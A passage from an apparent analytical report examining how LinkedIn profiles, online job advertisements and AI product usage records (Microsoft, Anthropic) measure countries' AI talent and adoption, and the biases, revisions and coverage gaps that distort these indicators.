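|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.95 | 1.01% | 4.4% | outside top 15 |
| United States | 2.02 | outside top 15 | 9.0% | 1.22 |
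| Germany | 1.83 | 1.15% | 7.8% | 0.17 |
| Canada | 1.54 | 1.01% | 10.2% | 1.23 |
| Singapore | 1.43 | 1.82% | 7.8% | 1.36 |
| Israel | 1.38 | 2.10% | 6.4% | outside top 15 |
| Luxembourg | outside top 15 | 1.60% | 15.6% | 5.23 |

India has by far the highest penetration but less than half of Israel's concentration. Both can be true because penetration compares people in the same occupations, while concentration divides by all members, including the many who have nothing to do with technology. India's concentration rose 120 percent between 2019 and 2025, an increase second only to that of the United Arab Emirates.

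Other discrepancies are harder to explain. LinkedIn reported in April 2026 that hiring of AI engineers in India had grown by 59.5 percent in a year, according to LatestLY's *Hiring Surge in India* (2026). The AI Index puts the growth at 4.4 percent, but relative to all hiring. If both figures described the same people and the same year, overall hiring in India would have had to grow by more than 50 percent. They probably use different periods or definitions, and a reader would get a very different idea of the Indian market depending on which one they saw.

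Migration figures can disagree on whether a country is gaining or losing AI talent. The Indian news site ThePrint, citing the same AI Index Report, reported 2025 net outflows of AI talent of 16.9 for India, 7.1 for Canada and 2.4 for Germany, but LinkedIn's data show Canada and Germany gaining talent. The outflow figures presumably count a narrower group, such as researchers. Stanford HAI also finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, while LinkedIn still shows the country as a net importer. Both findings can be true, because a falling inflow can still exceed the outflow. A government worried about a brain drain would still want to know which group it is losing.

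### Who is on LinkedIn

The OECD normally includes a country only if LinkedIn covers at least 40 percent of its labour force and records at least ten AI hires in any given month. India does not reach 40 percent, but the OECD includes it because of its growing importance in the world economy, and warns that the results may not give as full a picture as they do for other countries. India tops the penetration ranking, and its figure is rarely quoted with that warning.

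Mainland China is not among the 48 countries and territories for which LinkedIn provides data to the AI Index. Japan and Russia are missing too, and South Africa is the only African country on the list. The "global average" in India's ratio therefore leaves out one of the two leading builders of AI, and the LinkedIn rankings can't be used to compare how many AI skills Chinese and Indian engineers list. A composite index that uses the data has to drop the indicator for missing countries or estimate a value, as Stanford's tool does by using the median.

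Low coverage can raise a country's score because the people who join LinkedIn first are not typical. AI specialists tend to live in cities, use English at work and deal with foreign employers, so they have more reason to join than farmers or shopkeepers. Suppose two countries each have 20 million workers, of whom 100,000 (0.5 percent) work in AI, and 90 percent of the AI workers in both countries have a profile.

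| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers on LinkedIn | 80% | 10% |
| LinkedIn members | 16 million | 2 million |
| AI workers on LinkedIn | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Measured AI talent concentration | 0.56% | 4.5% |

Country B appears to have eight times the concentration of country A, although the two workforces are identical. If LinkedIn membership in country B grew to 40 percent of workers and nothing else changed, the country would meet the OECD's threshold, but its measured concentration would still be about 1.1 percent, more than twice the true share. The threshold reduces this selection bias but does not remove it.

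Relative penetration compares people within the same occupation, which partly protects it from differences in who joins LinkedIn. But the members within an occupation can also be unrepresentative. Suppose half of a country's engineers work in big cities for firms with foreign clients, and 30 percent of them would list machine learning, compared with 5 percent of the rest. If every engineer were on LinkedIn, 17.5 percent would list it. If 90 percent of the big-city engineers and 10 percent of the others are members, the figure is 27.5 percent. This may well describe India, which has a large software-export industry and low LinkedIn coverage, but the published figures don't show how much of its 2.95 is due to this effect.

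High coverage doesn't make the data representative either. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (2026), a study of American workers' careers, warns that LinkedIn profiles over-represent digitally engaged and highly skilled occupations even in the United States. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the figures also depend on how members use the site, which varies with professional and regional culture.

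### Why people list AI skills, and whether they have them

Listing a skill on LinkedIn is free and can improve a member's job prospects. In the hiring experiment reported in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), recruiters who were indifferent to AI skills would have invited a candidate half the time. For software engineers, the predicted probability of an invitation rose to about 60 percent with self-reported AI skills and 71 percent with a LinkedIn certificate. For graphic designers, self-reported AI skills made almost no difference, and 43.8 percent of recruiters in that field expressed negative views of AI skills. The incentive to list AI skills therefore depends on occupation and probably on country, since members have more reason to list them where many people compete for software jobs.

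The definition of an AI skill is also loose. The fastest-growing "AI engineering" skills in the United States in 2025 were AI agents, AI productivity and AI strategy, ahead of any skill whose name suggests training a model. Stanford HAI classes prompting and the use of Microsoft Copilot as literacy, but a consultant who lists AI productivity and AI strategy has two engineering skills, which is enough to count as AI talent. This is a serious weakness when judging whether a country can build advanced AI, though the consultant may be quite relevant to whether its firms can put AI to use.

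Many people who have AI skills don't list them. *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023) found no skills listed on 27 percent of the LinkedIn profiles in one sample and 28 percent in another. LinkedIn's engineers noted in *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example* (2017) that ideal candidates may not list every skill they have, so their search system for recruiters also estimated members' expertise from other signals, such as seniority and endorsements by colleagues. A much smaller study, *Endorsement Deduction and Ranking in Social Networks* (2015), found an evident omission or inconsistency in practically every profile it sampled from a community of 3,250 members.

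The best recent comparison of claimed and tested skills comes from recruitment. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied applicants for a junior web-development job that required React, JavaScript and CSS. An AI system interviewed applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rated each skill. About 21 percent of those who completed the interview received the lowest rating on at least one of these skills that they had listed, meaning they answered none of the questions on it correctly. For 7.5 percent, this was true of all three skills. An audit of 720 earlier candidates for various jobs found almost the same overall rate, 21.6 percent.

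The system's ratings look sound. A senior developer judged 60 of the interviews without knowing its scores and agreed with 96.1 percent of its skill ratings. He gave a lower rating in all seven cases of disagreement, so the true rate of overstated skills may be slightly higher than the system found. Younger and less experienced applicants overstated their skills more often.

The result doesn't apply directly to national figures. The researchers tested web programming, not AI, and used job applicants' résumés, and only a quarter of those invited finished the interview. Still, the rate was one in five for well-known skills that an employer was about to check. This suggests that claims about newer and vaguer skills, which nobody checks, are at least as unreliable.

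Overstated skills distort the ratio between two countries' AI talent concentrations only if the rate of overstatement differs between them. Suppose one country has a measured concentration of 1.5 percent and another 1.0 percent. If 40 percent of the first country's AI talent and 10 percent of the second's can't do what they list, both have a true concentration of 0.9 percent. Aka and colleagues found that overstatement varies with age and experience, so a country with a young workforce may well have more of it than one with an older workforce.

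Profiles can also change faster than the workforce does. The commercial property firm CBRE (2026) used LinkedIn data to count 751,000 technology workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada in mid-2026, up 45 percent from 517,000 a year earlier (CBRE, 2025). The news site The State of AI (2026) reported that the number of AI-skilled workers had risen by about 426,000 in two years, while American technology employment grew by only about 173,000 jobs across 2024 and 2025, on a base of around six million.

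The comparison is a little unfair, since net job growth doesn't show when firms hire people with AI skills to replace others who leave. But CBRE itself attributed the 2025 increase to employers retraining and redeploying existing staff. A data engineer whose title changes to AI engineer adds one to the count without changing employer. Some of these workers have learned something valuable, as The State of AI accepts, but the count can't separate them from those who have only updated a profile.

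### Checks against official data

The World Bank and LinkedIn made the main early attempt to validate the data in *World Bank Group-LinkedIn Data Insights* (Zhu, Fritzler and Orlowski, 2018), which covered 100 countries with at least 100,000 LinkedIn members each, 148 industries and 50,000 skill categories. They aimed to document whom LinkedIn covers, and to build and validate measures of skills, industry employment and migration. Their entry requirement was far looser than the OECD's, since 100,000 members is a tiny fraction of the workforce in a large country. According to The Living Library's *Digital Data for Development*, the resulting website showed only industries for which the two organisations thought LinkedIn's data was comprehensive enough to give an emerging picture. The study remains the reference for how LinkedIn calculates its skill and migration measures, but it predates ChatGPT,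 AI literacy as a category and the recent rush to add AI skills to profiles.

*Professional Gender Gaps Across US Cities* (2018) found a high correlation between the gender ratios in LinkedIn's data and those from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is good evidence that American profiles reflect who works where. It is weaker evidence about skills, because people have more reason to misstate their machine learning skills than their gender, and it doesn't apply to countries where LinkedIn covers few workers.

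More recent evidence tests parts of the chain. Aka and colleagues compared claimed skills with tested ones, and The State of AI compared growth in profiles with growth in jobs. Neither covers more than a few countries or one kind of worker. A proper validation would give the same AI test to a random sample of LinkedIn members in, say, India, Germany and Brazil, and to a sample of workers who are not on LinkedIn. Without one, it's reasonable to trust a large gap between two well-covered countries with similar workforces, and to treat a small gap, or any rank for a country below the threshold, as weak evidence.

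### What the data are good for

Despite these faults, the data would be hard to replace with official statistics. The State of AI points out that no government agency has a standard occupation code for the workers CBRE counts. Official surveys also take time to run and revise, while LinkedIn can report a change in hiring within weeks. The World Bank and LinkedIn likewise argued for their project that profiles give a more timely view of new and rapidly changing digital industries than official sources do.

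LinkedIn data is also useful because it can break AI talent down by industry, gender, city and previous job. A national survey of a few thousand people cannot do this for an occupation that makes up 1 percent of the workforce. Stanford HAI reports, for example, that 26.9 percent of Americans moving into AI engineer jobs came from software engineering and 13.3 percent from data science. A ministry planning retraining courses could use figures like these even if the estimated level of AI talent is wrong, because a roughly constant bias affects changes and breakdowns less than it affects rankings.

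Reweighting could fix part of the coverage problem by giving more weight to members from groups that LinkedIn under-represents, so that the mix matches an official labour-force survey. In the example of the engineers, a statistician who knew that half of them work outside the big cities would weight the two groups equally. Averaging 30 and 5 percent gives the correct figure of 17.5 percent. *Enhancing the Demand for Labour survey by including skills* (2019) used a related technique, calibration, to combine skills in Polish online job advertisements with an official survey of labour demand.

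The correction works only if the LinkedIn members in each group resemble the non-members. If the few provincial engineers on LinkedIn are the most ambitious ones, the weighted figure will still be too high. Reweighting also can't correct false claims or create data for a country with hardly any members. And because LinkedIn releases only aggregated figures, outside statisticians can't reweight them without the company's help. LinkedIn could start by publishing, alongside each country's AI figures, the share of workers it covers in each occupation and region.

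## What do online job advertisements show about a country's use of AI?

Online job advertisements record the skills employers ask for, unlike LinkedIn profiles, which record the skills workers claim. The American data company Lightcast calculates the share of each country's online advertisements in which employers seek AI skills, and Stanford HAI publishes the results in its annual AI Index Report. The indicator had no weight in the November 2024 edition of Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, but news sites and policy analysts still quote it as a sign of how fast countries are taking up AI.

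### From a web page to a national share

According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company's software collects advertisements from job boards and employers' websites, and has drawn on more than 220,000 sources over the years. One job often appears on several sites, so Lightcast compares job titles, employers and locations and treats a match within 60 days as a duplicate. This removes up to 80 percent of the advertisements it collects. An advertisement that an employer posts every day for a year is still counted six times.

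Software then extracts the skills from each text, 13 on average. It uses the surrounding words to work out, for instance, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. Stanford HAI counts an advertisement as an AI job if the text includes at least one skill from a list of more than 300:

share = advertisements that include at least one AI skill ÷ all advertisements × 100

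The list includes machine learning and PyTorch, a toolkit for training models, but also screen readers, interactive kiosks, thermal imaging analysis and optical character recognition. A clinic's advertisement for someone to look after its check-in kiosks could therefore add as much to the national figure as a laboratory's advertisement for someone to train a frontier model.

Some of this breadth is deliberate. In *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*, O'Kane (2024) calls the method a "basket of skills" and says it can cover both a software engineer who builds a model and a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT for copyediting. O'Kane, then Lightcast's director of research, suggests separating the two. The headline share counts both, so it mixes building capability with absorptive capacity.

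### The 2025 figures and their revisions

The 2026 AI Index charts 22 countries and territories but omits mainland China, India, Japan and anywhere in Africa. The table shows some of the 2025 shares beside the 2024 shares from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The last column gives Lightcast's estimate of how much its 2025 advertisement counts changed when it added national sources in January 2026.

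| Country or territory | 2024 share, as first published | 2025 share | Change in 2025 count from new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3.27% | 4.69% | not listed |
| Hong Kong | 1.89% | 3.48% | not listed |
| Spain | 1.24% | 3.31% | 20% |
| Canada | 1.41% | 3.00% | 8% |
| United States | 1.79% | 2.56% | not listed |
| Chile | 0.65% | 2.41% | 15% |
| Britain | 1.26% | 1.93% | 3% |
| Belgium | 1.31% | 1.36% | 40% |
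| Germany | 1.15% | 1.13% | 20% |
| Netherlands | 1.25% | 1.04% | 30% |
| France | 1.10% | 0.99% | 11% |
| Croatia | 0.13% | 0.38% | not listed |

Spain rose from 12th to fourth, Chile rose from 19th to tenth, and the Netherlands fell from 11th to 18th. New sources made the Dutch total 30 percent larger, which could account for the whole Dutch fall. If those sources contained no AI advertisements, the larger total alone would cut the AI share from 1.25 to 0.96 percent, which is below the published figure. They probably contained some, so the actual effect was probably smaller.

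In November 2025, Lightcast introduced a new model for recognising skills in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch text, and warned users to expect shifts. The share of job advertisements asking for AI skills then rose steeply in Spain, Chile and Mexico, and fell in Germany, Austria, France and the Netherlands. The new model may have caused part of this pattern, but so could real differences in demand.

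Stanford HAI accepts that revisions can change past counts but says that year-on-year trends remain consistent. The direction of a trend may well hold after a revision, but its size sometimes changes. Comparing the two editions gives a 43 percent rise in the American share. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) puts the rise at 55 percent, which implies that the company has since lowered its 2024 figure to about 1.6 percent. The effect of an earlier revision also varied by country. Lightcast's *Changes to Volumes in the Global Postings within Talent Analyst* reports that the 2024 counts changed by 44 percent in Denmark, 34 percent in Luxembourg and zero in Singapore.

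### Hiring plans, skills and working systems

An advertisement shows that an employer says it wants to hire someone. It doesn't show that the employer found anyone, that the new employee had the skill, or that the firm uses an AI system. In its methodology, Lightcast describes advertisements as "recruitment marketing" and warns that they are not the same as vacancies. It is less careful on its promotional page *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), where it treats AI skills in advertisements as evidence that firms have moved past experimentation to real investment.

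Suppose a bank with 10,000 employees trains 2,000 of them to use AI and advertises 500 jobs without mentioning it. A software firm grows from 50 people to 150, all of whom use AI, and mentions AI in all 100 of its advertisements. If these were a country's only employers, 100 of its 600 job advertisements, or 17 percent, would mention AI. All 100 would come from the software firm, which has only 7 percent of the country's AI users. A firm that buys a finished AI service from a supplier, as many small firms do, may also advertise no AI jobs. The retraining that CBRE described in North America often needs no advertisement either.

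Staff turnover also distorts AI's share of job advertisements. Suppose AI specialists make up 2 percent of the workforce in two countries, and employers advertise every job that falls vacant. In the first country, 10 percent of all workers leave their jobs each year, so AI jobs make up 2 percent of advertisements. In the second, 30 percent of AI specialists leave each year but only 10 percent of other workers do, so AI jobs make up 5.8 percent of advertisements, even though the proportion of AI specialists in the workforce is the same.

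A country's mix of industries also affects its share of advertisements that mention AI skills. In the United States in 2025, these skills appeared in 13.2 percent of advertisements in the information sector and 0.5 percent of those in waste management and administrative support. Schmidt, Pilgrim and Mourougane (2023), in *What is the role of data in jobs*, found that differences in labour demand were the main reason the same sectors varied in data intensity between Britain, Canada and the United States. City economies have an advantage on this measure. Singapore leads the country ranking with 4.69 percent, but Washington, D.C. reached 6.18 percent, and Lightcast suggests that AI jobs cluster in urban areas.

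### Which jobs reach the internet

Online advertisements over-represent some kinds of vacancy. O'Kane notes that shops often rely on window signs, while technology firms nearly always recruit online. She also thinks that jobs developing AI are more likely to appear online than jobs that only use it, which would make the indicator reflect AI development more than AI use. In countries where many people find work through relatives or at the factory gate, the online total may consist mostly of office jobs in large cities. The AI share will then look high, for the same reason that low LinkedIn membership can raise measured talent concentration.

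*Burning Glass Technologies data use in policy relevant analysis*, an OECD study by Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021), compared data from Lightcast, then called Burning Glass Technologies, with official employment by occupation in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, Britain and the United States for 2010 to 2019. Cammeraat and Squicciarini judged the data's statistical properties to be good overall and proposed weights to make it representative by occupation. *Adaptively selecting occupations to detect skill shortages from online job ads* (2019) reports that professionals and managers accounted for 52.8 percent of advertisements in the Australian data in 2018 but 36.2 percent of employment, which shows why weights are needed.

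Employment is an imperfect benchmark for online job advertisements because occupations with high turnover need more advertisements per worker. Official vacancy counts are better, and a 2024 OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, used them for Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Postings matched the official counts considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. This is a problem for the indicator because AI jobs are concentrated in a few occupations and industries. All four countries are large and English-speaking, so the comparison is weak evidence about countries such as Croatia or Chile.

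Coverage can also depend on a few websites. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) cites research in which the job board CareerBuilder covered about 35 percent of American vacancies and Reed about 40 percent of British ones. In a hypothetical country, a general board carries 80,000 advertisements, 1 percent of them for AI jobs, and a technology board carries 20,000, 10 percent of them for AI jobs. AI jobs then make up 2.8 percent of all advertisements. A data collector would report 1 percent if it lost access to the technology board and 10 percent if it lost access to the general board.

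Public employment services can fill some of the gaps, but their listings are also skewed. In Poland, *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics* (2024) found that public bodies and low-paid jobs make up a larger share of these listings than of vacancies in general. *The Pay and Non-Pay Content of Job Ads* (2024) uses a Norwegian government database that holds virtually every publicly posted vacancy. Since 2015, about 80 percent of these have come from online boards. A statistical office with such a database could use it to measure the error in Lightcast's AI share for its country. *Methodological issues related to the use of online labour market data* (Fabo and Kurekova, 2022), a review for the International Labour Organization, found that many studies ignore the weaknesses of their data.

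### Fashionable mentions and posts that nobody means to fill

O'Kane warns that employers may add AI skills to advertisements because of hype. To guard against this, researchers at Lightcast and the OECD counted a job only if its advertisement listed at least one "specific" AI skill, as opposed to a "generic" one. The AI Index has no such requirement, which probably has a large effect on its figures. Between its 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of American advertisements with a skill from the broad "artificial intelligence" group rose from 0.94 to 1.70 percent, while the share with a machine learning skill rose only from 0.92 to 0.99 percent. Most of the recent American growth therefore seems to come from general mentions of AI, which may reflect wider use, hype or both, and much less from demand for people who can build models.

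Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, looks only at job titles, because the body of an advertisement can mention AI in ways unrelated to the role. In early 2026, 822 standardised American job titles, or 8.3 percent, each had at least five advertisements with AI in the title, up from 2.6 percent in 2022. They included "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)". Indeed's researchers concede that an employer may put AI in a title to look innovative. They also left out Italy, because "ai" is an ordinary Italian word meaning "to the".

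The share of a country's job advertisements that mention AI can differ several-fold depending on what counts as a mention. Lightcast puts Singapore's share at 4.69 percent for 2025, and PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* gives 5.3 percent. Indeed found a share of about 23 percent in January 2026, according to HRD's *Singapore job ads seeking AI skills up in January*. The definition also affects comparisons between countries. Singapore's share is 1.8 times the American share in Lightcast's data, but more than five times in Indeed's, if the January figure is compared with Indeed's American figure of 4.2 percent for December 2025.

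Some employers advertise jobs they don't intend to fill, perhaps to collect résumés or to appear to be growing. Lightcast removes spam and pyramid schemes, but its methodology includes no check on whether an employer hired anyone and no estimate of how common these "ghost jobs" are. They would distort the AI share only if they were more or less common among AI jobs than among others. In a hypothetical case where 30 percent of AI advertisements and 10 percent of the rest were for ghost jobs, a measured share of 2.56 percent would correspond to a true share of 2.0 percent. An error of that size in the American figure alone would move the United States from ninth place to tenth, behind Chile.

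### Do AI advertisements track adoption?

The best evidence that job advertisements reflect AI use comes from American firms. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used Lightcast's record of nearly all American online advertisements and treated mentions of generative AI as a sign that a firm had adopted it. He checked this measure against earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and found that the two corresponded strongly across industries, with more advertisements mentioning generative AI where more calls described using it. This agreement supports the measure's validity, but both sources rely on what firms choose to say in public, so an industry eager to seem modern would score high on both.

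Schubert's main result gives some indirect support for using job advertisements as an indicator of AI use. Firms that labour-market pressure had pushed into more remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 later mentioned generative AI more often in their advertisements. He estimates that 10 percentage points more remote hiring raised the share of advertisements mentioning it by 0.4 percentage points, partly because remote work led firms to hire for technical and managerial skills. If these mentions were only noise, they would be unlikely to follow earlier hiring in this way. He acknowledges that the indicator misses employees who use AI informally.

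Job advertisements are also somewhat related to the ability to build AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) found that start-ups with more AI job advertisements had significantly more AI patents. The same was true of start-ups with more social-media posts and news reports about AI. In its main analysis, the study could not reject the hypothesis that all three measures had the same effect, so advertisements may have added little information about these firms beyond what publicity provided.

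In a German experiment reported in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers gave some participants in a survey of tax advisers information about automation, which raised their plans to adopt AI by 13 percent relative to the average. They then tracked the firms' vacancies for four months in Germany's largest vacancy database and found no detectable change in job advertising. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.19 percentage points to a rise of 0.50. Four months is short, and the plans may not have led to adoption, but a country's early uptake of AI could go undetected in such data.

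The share of job advertisements that mention AI is a poor guide to how many people use it. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), the average firm in the sample posted about 334 advertisements a month, and only 2.3 percent of them expected applicants to use AI tools. About 43 percent of American workers told Indeed that they regularly used AI at work in 2025. Many of them presumably hold jobs whose advertisements never mentioned it.

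### Comparisons the data can support

Job advertisements are most safely used to track change within one country, because turnover, industry mix and hiring customs usually shift slowly. Lightcast also reprocesses its whole archive every month, so a skill added to its list in 2025 is counted in older advertisements too. A series from a single edition is therefore much better than figures copied from successive reports, although new sources can still affect it. Lightcast's *Lighcast Postings (US)* attributes a rise in American advertisements from June 2025 partly to job boards that the company had added or reintroduced.

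The share of advertisements that mention AI can rise because other hiring falls, so reports of the share should also give the number of AI advertisements. At the end of 2025, the number of American technology advertisements on Indeed that mentioned AI was 45 percent above its February 2020 level, while the number of all technology advertisements was 34 percent below its level then. The AI share had therefore grown about 2.2-fold, but it would have grown 1.5-fold even if the number of AI advertisements had not changed.

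Comparisons between industries in one country are also fairly informative, provided that the industries recruit online to a similar extent. Only very large gaps between countries deserve much trust, and only as evidence of advertised demand. Canada, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, at 3.00, 2.92 and 2.87 percent, are effectively tied. AI World, a site that follows AI in Europe, admits that critics might call the indicator a far-fetched proxy, but still concludes from it that "some countries are clearly adapting faster than others". Spain's share is nearly three times Germany's in Lightcast's data, but in Indeed's study of job titles, Germany ranks first among the five European countries, with AI in 4.2 percent of titles, and Spain ranks fourth, with 2.3 percent.

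## What do usage records from AI products show about a country?

Many people use chatbots in jobs whose advertisements never mentioned AI, but their computers can still record that use. Microsoft uses such records from Windows computers to estimate how many people in each country use AI. Anthropic publishes usage figures by country for its chatbot, Claude, and researchers at the World Bank and the OECD estimate use from web traffic. These figures reflect actual use more closely than profiles or job advertisements do, but each source covers only some products and devices, and its publisher has to estimate or ignore the rest.

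### From Windows computers to a whole country

Microsoft's AI User Share estimates the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues, explains how Microsoft's AI for Good Lab calculates it for 147 economies. The lab starts with the share of active Windows users who visit any of 19 AI sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

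"Active" means at least 90 minutes of use in a month. The threshold seems to apply to all of a person's computer use, and a single visit to a listed site seems to be enough to count someone as an AI user. Misra and colleagues want to leave out people who do most of their computing elsewhere, since their rare Windows sessions would make AI use look less common than it is. Suppose 250 of 1,000 Windows users visit an AI site, but only ten of those 250 are among the 200 users who fall below the threshold. Dropping the 200 light users raises the share from 25 to 30 percent.

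The next steps extend the result from Windows users to everyone of working age:

desktop share = share of active Windows users who visit AI sites × device factor

mobile share = desktop share × mobile factor

AI User Share = desktop share + mobile share − (desktop share × mobile share)

The device factor stands for access to a computer. Misra and colleagues divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to estimate how many PCs and tablets of all makes a country has, and divide that by its working-age population. They then rescale the result so that the lowest country gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If the lowest country had 0.05 devices per working-age person and the 90th-percentile country had 1.05, a country with 0.15 would get a factor of 0.19, and the lowest country's factor would be twice its number of devices per working-age person.

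The mobile factor is a country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, as measured by the web analytics firm StatCounter. This assumes that the split between mobile and desktop is the same for AI use as for web browsing. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its regional average, the average replaces it. The last term of the formula removes the double counting of people who use both kinds of device.

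### Where few people share their data

Windows users can refuse to send Microsoft diagnostic data, and in parts of Europe the vast majority do. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, Misra and colleagues blend its figure with the average for the world:

adjusted share = (w × country's raw share) + ((1 − w) × world average), where w = country's opt-in rate ÷ average opt-in rate

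The table shows all the steps for an invented country with an opt-in rate of 20 percent, against an average of 50 percent, so w is 0.4.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active Windows users who visit AI sites | observed | 40% |
| Blend with a world average of 15% | 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 15 | 25% |
| Apply a device factor of 0.55 | 25 × 0.55 | 13.75% |
| Apply a mobile factor of 1.5 | 13.75 × 1.5 | 20.6% |
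| Add desktop and mobile, subtract the overlap | 13.75 + 20.6 − 2.8 | 31.5% |

Without blending, the same country's share would be 47.7 percent. The assumption about how many people use AI on both a computer and a phone affects the result almost as much. Subtracting the product of the two shares is correct only if people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues accept that they probably are more likely, and expect a slight overestimate. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the country's share would be 20.6 percent, a third lower than the published figure. The true share is presumably between 20.6 percent and the published figure.

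Blending makes the figures steadier, but it also brings countries' figures closer together. Two countries with raw shares of 40 and 10 percent and the same low opt-in rate would come out at 25 and 13, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 12. The method also uses a world average that includes India and Nigeria to stand in for people who share no data. That average is a poor guess for a rich European country and probably pushes the figures for such countries down.

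The European results for the first half of 2025 look consistent with this. Bulgaria, Finland, Italy, Czechia, Poland, Germany and Denmark fall between 25.4 and 26.7 percent, although Denmark's GDP per head is more than four times Bulgaria's. The similarity may be partly real, but Misra and colleagues don't list opt-in rates by country, so a reader can't tell how much of it comes from the blending.

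### One estimate for many countries

Misra and colleagues made separate estimates only for countries with at least two million people and enough traffic, and 111 of the 147 economies qualified. They pooled the others into small regions and gave every country in a region the same figure. Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and at least eight other West African countries therefore all have an AI User Share of 8.71 percent, although Ghana's GDP per head is $2,260 and Mali's is $869, and Nigeria has more people than the others in the group combined. Ranking these countries by AI use would be meaningless, as would plotting each one as a separate point on a chart of AI use against income.

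The same paper lists AI use as a share of people with internet access, where pooling produces strange results. Dividing 8.71 percent by each country's internet access gives 12.7 percent for Ghana and 48.2 percent for Burkina Faso. Burundi, which has the East African average and a GDP per head of $193, gets 55 percent, ahead of Norway. Misra and colleagues exclude pooled countries from their own analysis of internet users, but anyone who downloads the table could easily miss the distinction.

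One analysis takes the countries that have their own estimates and compares the 15 with the lowest internet access to the rest. AI users make up 23 percent of internet users in those 15 countries and 20 percent in the others. The analysis concludes that poor access limits AI use in the 15 countries more than low demand does. However, its device factor may explain some of the result. The factor has a floor of 0.1, which raises estimates most where computers are scarcest, and dividing by internet access then magnifies the error.

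### What Microsoft's researchers checked

Misra and colleagues support the measure by comparing it with other rankings. Its top five economies also rank in the top 20 of several other AI indices. This is a loose test, since a list of rich, well-connected countries would also meet it. The ranking broadly agrees with a World Bank ranking based on ChatGPT's web traffic for countries such as Singapore, Canada and the United States, but differs for small economies. Suriname is near the top of the World Bank's list, while Microsoft assigns it a regional average of 8.34 percent.

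The third comparison uses Google searches for "ChatGPT". Misra and colleagues write that search interest is exceptionally high in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama, and they take this as confirmation that internet users in developing countries are enthusiastic about AI. But in their table, AI users make up 12 percent of internet users in Sri Lanka and 16 percent in Peru, both below the average. These two countries are therefore evidence against either their measure of AI use or the use of search interest to test it.

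AI User Share also correlates closely with national income, partly because the formula multiplies by the number of computers. None of the comparisons uses a survey that asked people whether they use AI.

### The leaderboard

Microsoft now publishes the measure as a regular ranking. Microsoft (2026) covers the second half of 2025, and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figures came out on September 21, 2026, and press coverage included RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026) and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Rakt (2026), in *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA*, reported that France had moved up to fourth.

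| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

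The United States, which builds most of the leading models, ranked 23rd, 24th, 21st and 21st in these four editions. Its rank changed little, in line with the headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), but its share of users rose by 1.7 points in the second quarter, compared with one point worldwide. South Korea climbed from 25th to 12th in a year.

The 40-point gap between the Emirates and the United States is probably too large to come from the method's errors alone. Smaller gaps are much less reliable. In the first quarter of 2026, Taiwan, the United States, Denmark, Germany and Poland ranked 20th to 24th, with figures from 31.8 down to 31.0 percent. A small change in any one country's mobile factor could change their order.

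### Claude use per head

Anthropic counts use of its own product directly, so it has no need to extrapolate from computers to phones. Anthropic (2026) is a recent edition of the company's Economic Index and deals mainly with what people do with Claude. The country measure, the Anthropic AI Usage Index, dates from the September 2025 edition:

index = country's share of Claude.ai use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age people

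Anthropic's index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a country with 2 percent of use and 1 percent of working-age people scores 2.0. Anthropic's September 2025 report gives Singapore 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. According to Anthropic's page on geography, the United States accounts for 21.6 percent of all Claude use, and India ranks second. India's position therefore depends on whether one counts total use or use per head, as it does in Stanford's tool.

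Like the scores in Stanford's tool, the index is relative, so it can fall in a country where use is growing. If use of Claude doubled everywhere, every country's index would stay the same.

City economies probably rank higher in usage records, as they do in job advertisements. Washington, D.C. uses Claude 3.82 times as much as expected from its share of the US population.

### Estimates from web traffic

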